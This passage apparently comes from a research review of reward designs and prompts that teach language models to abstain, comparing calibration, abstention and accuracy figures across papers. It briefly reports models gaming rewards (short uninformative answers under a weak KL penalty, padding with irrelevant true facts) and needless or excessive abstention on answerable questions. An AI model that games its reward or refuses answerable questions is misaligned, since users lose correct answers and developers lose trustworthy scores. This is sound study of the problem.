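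RLCR does not reduce the number of false answers by itself, because the model still answers every question. On HotpotQA, about 38% of its answers were wrong, compared with 37% after training with a right-or-wrong reward. RLCR helps when a user or a program acts on the stated confidence, for example by hiding answers with confidence below 0.5. Because the stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.69, hiding the least confident answers would remove many errors but also many correct answers.

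Damani and colleagues also trained a model with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, which implies the same 50% threshold as Wei and colleagues' reward. The model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, and its AUROC was 0.61. They measured both with a prompt that told the model never to abstain. The results therefore show that the reward taught exact confidence poorly, but they don't show that the model abstained on the wrong questions.

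Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, link stated confidence to abstention. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with rewards that favour honest probabilities. According to the conference version of the paper, the user sets a risk threshold, and the model abstains when its probability of being right falls below it. The model can also flag individual uncertain claims instead of withholding the whole response.

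On BeyondAIME, a difficult mathematics test, Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of correct to false answers improved when a model rejected its uncertain responses. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. The gain measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its false ones, so a model with a larger gain may still give fewer correct answers. A strict filter can also raise the ratio while leaving few answers.

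On SimpleQA, which covers factual questions unlike those in training, the 4-billion-parameter model had about the same calibration error as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but much lower accuracy. This suggests that a model can learn caution separately from facts. But a model with low accuracy would also be well calibrated if it always stated low confidence, so the result does not show that the model could tell which of its answers were correct.

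### A binary reward that pays for abstaining

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward with only two possible scores need not encourage guessing. Its reward, Binary RAR (for retrieval-augmented reward), gives a response 0 if the retrieved documents contradict it and 1 otherwise. The documents cannot contradict "I don't know", so that response receives 1.

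A program searches the web for documents about each training prompt, and a separate language model compares the policy's response with the most relevant passages. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real user requests. The table shows their results for the larger model. PopQA contains short factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and the test prompts for both allowed the model to say "I don't know". Some of the figures for correct answers are calculated from the paper's reported percentages.

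| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, correct | 20% | 18% |
| PopQA, wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| GPQA, correct | 49% | 44% |
| GPQA, wrong | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Correct claims per biography | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| All claims per biography | 30.0 | 13.6 |

When the prompt required an answer, the model's accuracy was slightly higher than before training, at 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA. In biographies, it removed about 16 of the 21 false claims and kept nearly all the correct ones.

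Always abstaining would earn the maximum reward, so something other than the reward must keep the model answering. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a single prompt is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $r$ is the reward. Every response without a contradiction is multiplied by the same factor, so the proportions among those responses do not change. The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* presents this as a theoretical reason why the method preserves the model's other abilities.

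Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and is wrong 75% of the time. The best policy almost never gives the wrong answers and keeps the 4-to-1 ratio of correct answers to abstentions, so it is correct 80% of the time and abstains 20% of the time. Always abstaining would earn the same reward but incur a larger penalty for moving further from the original model. With $\beta=0.001$, the value Chen and colleagues used for the larger model, the penalty is larger by only about 0.0016 points.

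That protection is weak when the policy is unsure which responses the documents contradict. An answer with a 90% chance of being acceptable earns 0.9 on average, while abstaining earns 1, and a penalty of a few thousandths of a point is too small to make up the difference. A model trained until it reached the best policy would abstain on almost anything it was unsure about. The trained model still answers 26.8% of PopQA questions wrongly, so training evidently stopped well before that point. Chen and colleagues end training early if performance on any of their general benchmarks falls by more than 10%. The original model also rarely abstained, which may have slowed the move toward abstaining, as it did in Jha and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

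In one of their tests, a weaker KL penalty ($\beta=0.001$) let the model earn the reward by writing very short, uninformative responses. Setting $\beta=0.003$ prevented this. Developers therefore have to choose the strength of the KL penalty carefully, as they would a reward for abstaining.

Chen and colleagues also tried a graded reward, the share of a response's claims that the documents support. It reduced false answers less than Binary RAR did. On AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of responses to general requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the graded reward and to 53.9 with Binary RAR. The model could raise its graded reward by adding true but irrelevant facts.

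However, Binary RAR detects only false claims that its documents contradict. If no document mentions a stranger's birthday, an invented date earns the same reward as "I don't know". This limits the method most for obscure facts.

### Abstaining when the model could have answered

*Abstain-R1* deducts a point when the model says "I don't know" to an answerable question. If the question is unanswerable, the model gets 0.3 points for saying so and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what information is missing. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference hidden from the model being trained.

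After imitation training and then reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable test questions, up from 9.4%. It also correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. On answerable questions, its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and its rate of needless abstention rose from 18.8% to 20.4%.

When abstaining on an answerable question carried no penalty, needless abstention rose to 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%, though the model also declined more unanswerable questions (82.4%). The full method improved on the original model, but a version trained without unanswerable questions was ten points more accurate on answerable ones, at 67.5%. That version declined only 4.4% of unanswerable questions.

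The table compares how many correct answers models lost by abstaining in different experiments. The fourth column gives the number lost for every ten errors avoided, and the last column gives an estimate of how many would have been lost by abstaining at random. These figures are approximate because the Abstain-R1 comparison includes a change in the training data, and training can also change what a model knows.

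| Comparison | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Correct answers lost per 10 errors avoided | If abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama with documents: right-or-wrong → three-way | 47.7% → 18.8% | 52.2% → 44.4% | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen: abstention reward −0.5 → 0.3 | 39.3% → 10.3% | 60.6% → 48.0% | 4.3 | 15.4 |
| *To Answer or to Abstain*: no abstention reward → separate reward per question | 43.6% → 27.9% | 55.2% → 52.9% | 1.5 | 12.7 |
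| Chen and colleagues, GPQA: before → after training | 50.0% → 28.3% | 49% → 44% | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| *Abstain-R1*, answerable questions: without → with unanswerable training questions | 32.0% → 22.4% | 67.5% → 57.2% | 10.7 | 21.1 |

In every case the models did much better than they would have by abstaining at random, so they must have had some usable information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong.

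The models in the table also lost far fewer correct answers per error avoided than the model in Yona and colleagues' simulation, which lost about 20 correct answers to avoid ten errors. That simulated model was right 75% of the time before it began to abstain, whereas most of the models in the table started near 50%, so it had more correct answers to lose and fewer errors to avoid. With the same rewards, a model that already answers most of its users' questions correctly could lose considerably more correct answers for each error it avoids.

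### Choosing the penalty

Whether a loss of correct answers is acceptable depends on how much harm errors do. If a correct answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, a change is worthwhile when it avoids more errors than it loses correct answers. Every change in the table except Abstain-R1's meets that standard. None of the changes is worthwhile if an error subtracts only a tenth of a point.

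*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty for wrong answers of 1 in homework help and 100 in medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, the model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. A group of eight or sixteen responses can rarely show whether the model's accuracy is above or below that level, since one error in 16 puts observed accuracy under 94%. The examples also assume that a developer can train for one use at a time. A general-purpose model may get both kinds of question, so it would need either to state a confidence that the user can act on or to be given the penalty in the prompt.

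A single penalty can also affect some users more than others. *To Answer or to Abstain* warns that models usually know less about minority cultures and less widely used languages. A reward based on the model's past success would then teach it to decline more questions on those subjects, which would reduce false answers but leave more users without an answer.

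## Whether telling the model how it will be scored changes its answers

A general-purpose model can match its caution to the harm an error would do only if its input contains some sign of the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. They call a question an open rubric if it states the rule and a closed rubric if it doesn't.

### Revealing the rule but not the answer

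Telling a model the scoring rule doesn't ruin a test the way giving it the reference answer would, because the model can't copy the answer from the rule. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, telling it that an error loses 3 points doesn't supply the date and changes only its reason to guess. In programming, developers can similarly state the requirements and hide the tests.

A badly written scoring rule can leak information about the answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions to see whether models abstain. Its prompt still offers 4 points for a correct answer, because leaving out that line might reveal that none of the options is correct.

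When a prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model can respond only to the average penalty it expects. Suppose half of graders deduct nothing for an error and half deduct 9 points. The average penalty is 4.5, so answering beats abstaining only when the model is more than 82% sure. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, which scores 0. If each prompt stated its penalty, the same model could answer for the lenient graders and abstain for the strict ones, scoring 0.30 on average.

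The best response to an unstated rule also depends on the scale the graders use. The same two graders could give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error, and either 0 or 0.9 for an abstention. For each grader alone, this rule is equivalent to the old one. But an abstention now earns 0.45 on average, so the model that is 60% sure should answer. If each prompt states the rule, the best response no longer depends on the scale.

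Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on the penalty for errors. A model that is 60% sure should answer if an error loses 1 point and abstain if it loses 3. A model that isn't told the penalty has to do the same thing in both cases, so at least one choice is wrong. A benchmark with an undisclosed penalty for errors therefore partly tests whether a developer guessed the penalty.

### Four leading models on SimpleQA

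Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA for the *Nature* version of their paper. The notes to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list the OpenAI model more precisely as GPT-5.2. The closed-rubric prompt contained only the question. The open-rubric prompt also stated the scoring system, with a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error, corresponding to confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Closed-rubric answers could not depend on the penalty because it wasn't in the prompt, so the researchers collected them once and scored them at all four penalties.

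They also tried a consistency check, in which they asked the model the same question twice and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two attempts disagreed. Suppose a model gives the right date 60% of the time and otherwise picks from many wrong dates. Without the check, it scores 0.60 when errors carry no penalty and 0.20 when each error loses a point. With the check, both attempts are right 36% of the time and almost never agree on a wrong date, so the score is about 0.36 either way. The check cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time.

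GPT-5's results followed this pattern. Under the closed rubric, it answered 49% of questions correctly, and the check lowered that to 42%. With a penalty of 1, its closed-rubric answers without the check scored 0.05, which implies that it got about 44% wrong and abstained on 7%. Stating the penalty raised the score to 0.18, and adding the check raised it to 0.30.

Even when told the penalty for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check at penalties of 3 and 9, because fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were right. Each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

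The experiment prompted finished models without changing their parameters. It shows that the choice of rubric can reverse the evaluation of a method for reducing errors. Whether open rubrics would lead to better models depends on how developers use the scores.

### The threshold and the offer to abstain

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether smaller models respond to the number itself, using 12 checkpoints from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. He later added larger models. His prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below the threshold. Some also included "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

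| Model | Extra line | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Yes | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

The rule made the models abstain more, but raising its threshold did not. Without the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the average abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. The models abstained 55% of the time when a sentence merely permitted abstention and gave no threshold, far more often than they did with the stated 75% threshold. With the extra line, the 12 checkpoints had little room to abstain more, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty, and their abstention rates barely changed.

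The model also decided inconsistently on up to 40% of questions, depending on the checkpoint, declining to answer at one threshold but answering at a higher one. No fixed estimate of its chance of being right would justify both choices, although the stated threshold might have changed its estimate.

Models' poor judgment of their own accuracy only partly explains the problem. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the threshold and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt contained no question or answer. Some may have relied on their own estimate instead of the stated probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the version with its own answers, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions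 hardly changed with the threshold.

Other studies also find that models respond only partly to the stakes. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) varied the points for correct answers, errors and refusals on multiple-choice questions. By Moon's account, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew but still did not always make the choices that would have earned the most points. They chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, so models can also be too cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* gave 11 leading models explicit penalties, including one of 100 points, and Moon lists it among the studies in which such prompts only partly changed when models abstained.

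An outside program can apply the threshold for the model. Moon had each checkpoint judge whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. With the extra line in the prompt, the models answered only 7% of the questions. But when the conversion was based on TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, the 75% threshold did worse than abstaining on every question, so the method needs labelled questions similar to those that users will ask.

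### Praise for caution

Developers can also convey what they want without numbers. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One praised hedging when uncertain, and the other praised confident, concise answers. They ran each combination of prompt and reasoning setting 24 times.

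| | Praise for caution | Praise for competence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, medium reasoning | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct, high reasoning | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Responses that hedged | 12.5–16.7% | 4.2% |
| Confident errors | 4 | 8 |

The accuracy gap at high reasoning is three problems, or about one standard error, so it may be chance. The shift in hedging is more plausible, but it also rests on a handful of responses. A program detected it by searching for words such as "might" and "probably". The competence prompt asked for brevity as well as confidence, so the model could have dropped hedges to keep its answers short. Neither prompt stated a penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would have chosen the right amount of caution.

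In a second test in the same paper, Ahmed and colleagues compared two prompts. One required exactly three DOIs, the identifiers of published papers. The other allowed up to three and let the model give none and say it was uncertain. With the second prompt, the model supplied no DOI in nearly 75% of its responses. With the first, it supplied three unique DOIs only 25% to 35% of the time. Their program checked the form of the DOIs, not whether they were genuine. As in Moon's results, offering the model a way to decline had a large effect.

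The researchers disclose that they work for the company that ran the study, and they tested only one model. Readers would need larger replications before relying on the size of any of these differences.

### Users who state no penalty

One objection to open rubrics is that they reduce a test's ecological validity, its resemblance to ordinary use. People who ask for a birthday rarely mention a penalty for a wrong date. A model could learn to be careful when it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing otherwise. Its open-rubric scores would then rise without users getting fewer false answers.

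The 12 checkpoints Moon tested abstained on 4% of questions when given no scoring rule and on 24% of the same questions when given a 50% threshold, with no change to their parameters. Ahmed and colleagues found that exam-style mathematics prompts lengthened GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning by about 300 characters, while accuracy rose by 2 points at medium reasoning and 12 points at high reasoning.

The objection is weaker where a company controls the prompt. A medical service can put its threshold in the instructions that precede every conversation, so its users don't have to. An open-rubric test measures whether the model would follow those instructions. It is weak evidence of how a general chatbot behaves when its developer has set no threshold. A closed-rubric test with a published penalty would suit that case better, because the model would receive an ordinary question and developers would still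 have a reason to reduce errors.

### Training with the penalty in the prompt

Prompting cannot show what a model would learn if its reward depended on the stated penalty. Wu and colleagues trained a model with such a reward before turning to stated confidence. They put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and used the matching penalty in the reward. The model's rate of false answers hardly changed with the threshold. They called the method unstable and blamed noise from training on many thresholds at once.

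He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace much of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without it, each abstention in the earlier group of three abstentions and five errors would have an advantage of +0.625 at a threshold of 50% and +5.625 at 90%. The division makes the advantage about +1.29 at both thresholds. The penalty's size still partly affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training. As a result, the updates were nearly the same whichever threshold the prompt stated.

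Removing the division restores the difference but creates another problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold $t$ approaches 1. Strict prompts can then dominate the updates to parameters that all prompts share. He and colleagues therefore scale the rewards:

$$R=\begin{cases}(1-t)^b & \text{correct answer}\\ 0 & \text{abstention}\\ -t(1-t)^{b-1} & \text{error.}\end{cases}$$

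At a threshold of 90%, setting $b=0$ gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −9 for an error, while $b=1$ gives 0.1 and −0.9. Both rewards shrink by the same factor, so the point at which answering becomes worthwhile does not change. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the $b=1$ version for evaluation and some of its training.

With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With $b$ fixed at 1, it failed to distinguish them. He and colleagues raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 to get a strong signal first and stability later. They trained Qwen3 models on 30,000 questions from competition mathematics and HotpotQA, with thresholds between 0 and 90% in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about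 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the abstention rates at different thresholds were nearly the same during training.

The next table compares three versions of the 30-billion-parameter model. The shortfall is the average amount by which the accuracy of the answers the model gave fell below the threshold, counting 0 where accuracy met the threshold. The score is the average reward with $b=1$ over thresholds from 0 to 90%. For RLCR, a program withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

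| Training | Test | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | All eight, pooled | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| RLCR | All eight, pooled | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| Threshold in the prompt | All eight, pooled | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | SimpleQA Verified | 9.4% | 0.372 | −0.309 |
| RLCR | SimpleQA Verified | 8.9% | 0.367 | −0.311 |
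| Threshold in the prompt | SimpleQA Verified | 8.3% | 0.368 | −0.132 |

The pooled results are good evidence that one model can adjust to a stated threshold without losing much ability. *Honesty over Accuracy*, which trained a separate model for each penalty, had argued that limited capacity would prevent this. The advantage over RLCR is less certain, because RLCR had the higher pooled score at 4 billion parameters (0.235 compared with 0.214).

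The results for obscure facts are much weaker. A shortfall of 0.368 on SimpleQA Verified implies that only about 9% of the answers the model gave were right, barely above the 8.3% it got right when it answered every question. It outscored the other versions by declining more questions, but it showed little ability to pick out the ones it could answer correctly. It also scored below zero, like the leading models at high penalties in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. The shortfall was only 0.009 on HotpotQA, which resembled part of the training data.

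The summary measures are also an insensitive test of whether a model follows the threshold. He and colleagues report broadly similar shortfalls and scores across all choices of $b$, including the fixed $b=1$ that failed to separate the thresholds during training. The change in abstention from one threshold to the next is more informative. When they raised the threshold one percentage point at a time on two years of AIME problems, abstention rose steadily, even between 90% and 95%, a range the model had not seen in training.

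### Whether the caution carries over

Moon's training experiment suggests that learned caution can depend heavily on wording. He trained OLMo 3 7B by imitation to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At the unseen threshold of 75%, it answered only 1% of questions. When he added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered 93% to 94%, although the prompt still stated the threshold. In another copy trained on four thresholds, abstention rose more regularly with the threshold, but the same sentence removed its caution too. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model did score better than the original at 75%, so the failure may be specific to OLMo.

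This experiment is not a fair test of behaviour without a rubric, because the training examples taught the model to always answer when the prompt stated no rule. As expected, it abstained less on such prompts than before. In He and colleagues' main comparisons, the prompt always states a threshold, so those results do not show how the model behaves when an ordinary user asks a question without stating one.

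A fixed penalty partly avoids the problem because it is the same for every training question. The model can learn a level of caution without the prompt mentioning the penalty, as Wei and colleagues' models appear to have done. But when He and colleagues trained a model with that reward and then stated different thresholds, its abstention rate hardly changed.

The two kinds of training can be combined. Rewards earned on prompts that state a penalty affect the model's answers to prompts without one only through shared parameters. A developer who wants caution in ordinary conversation could therefore also train on questions without a rubric, grading those with a chosen default penalty and the others with the penalty stated in the prompt.
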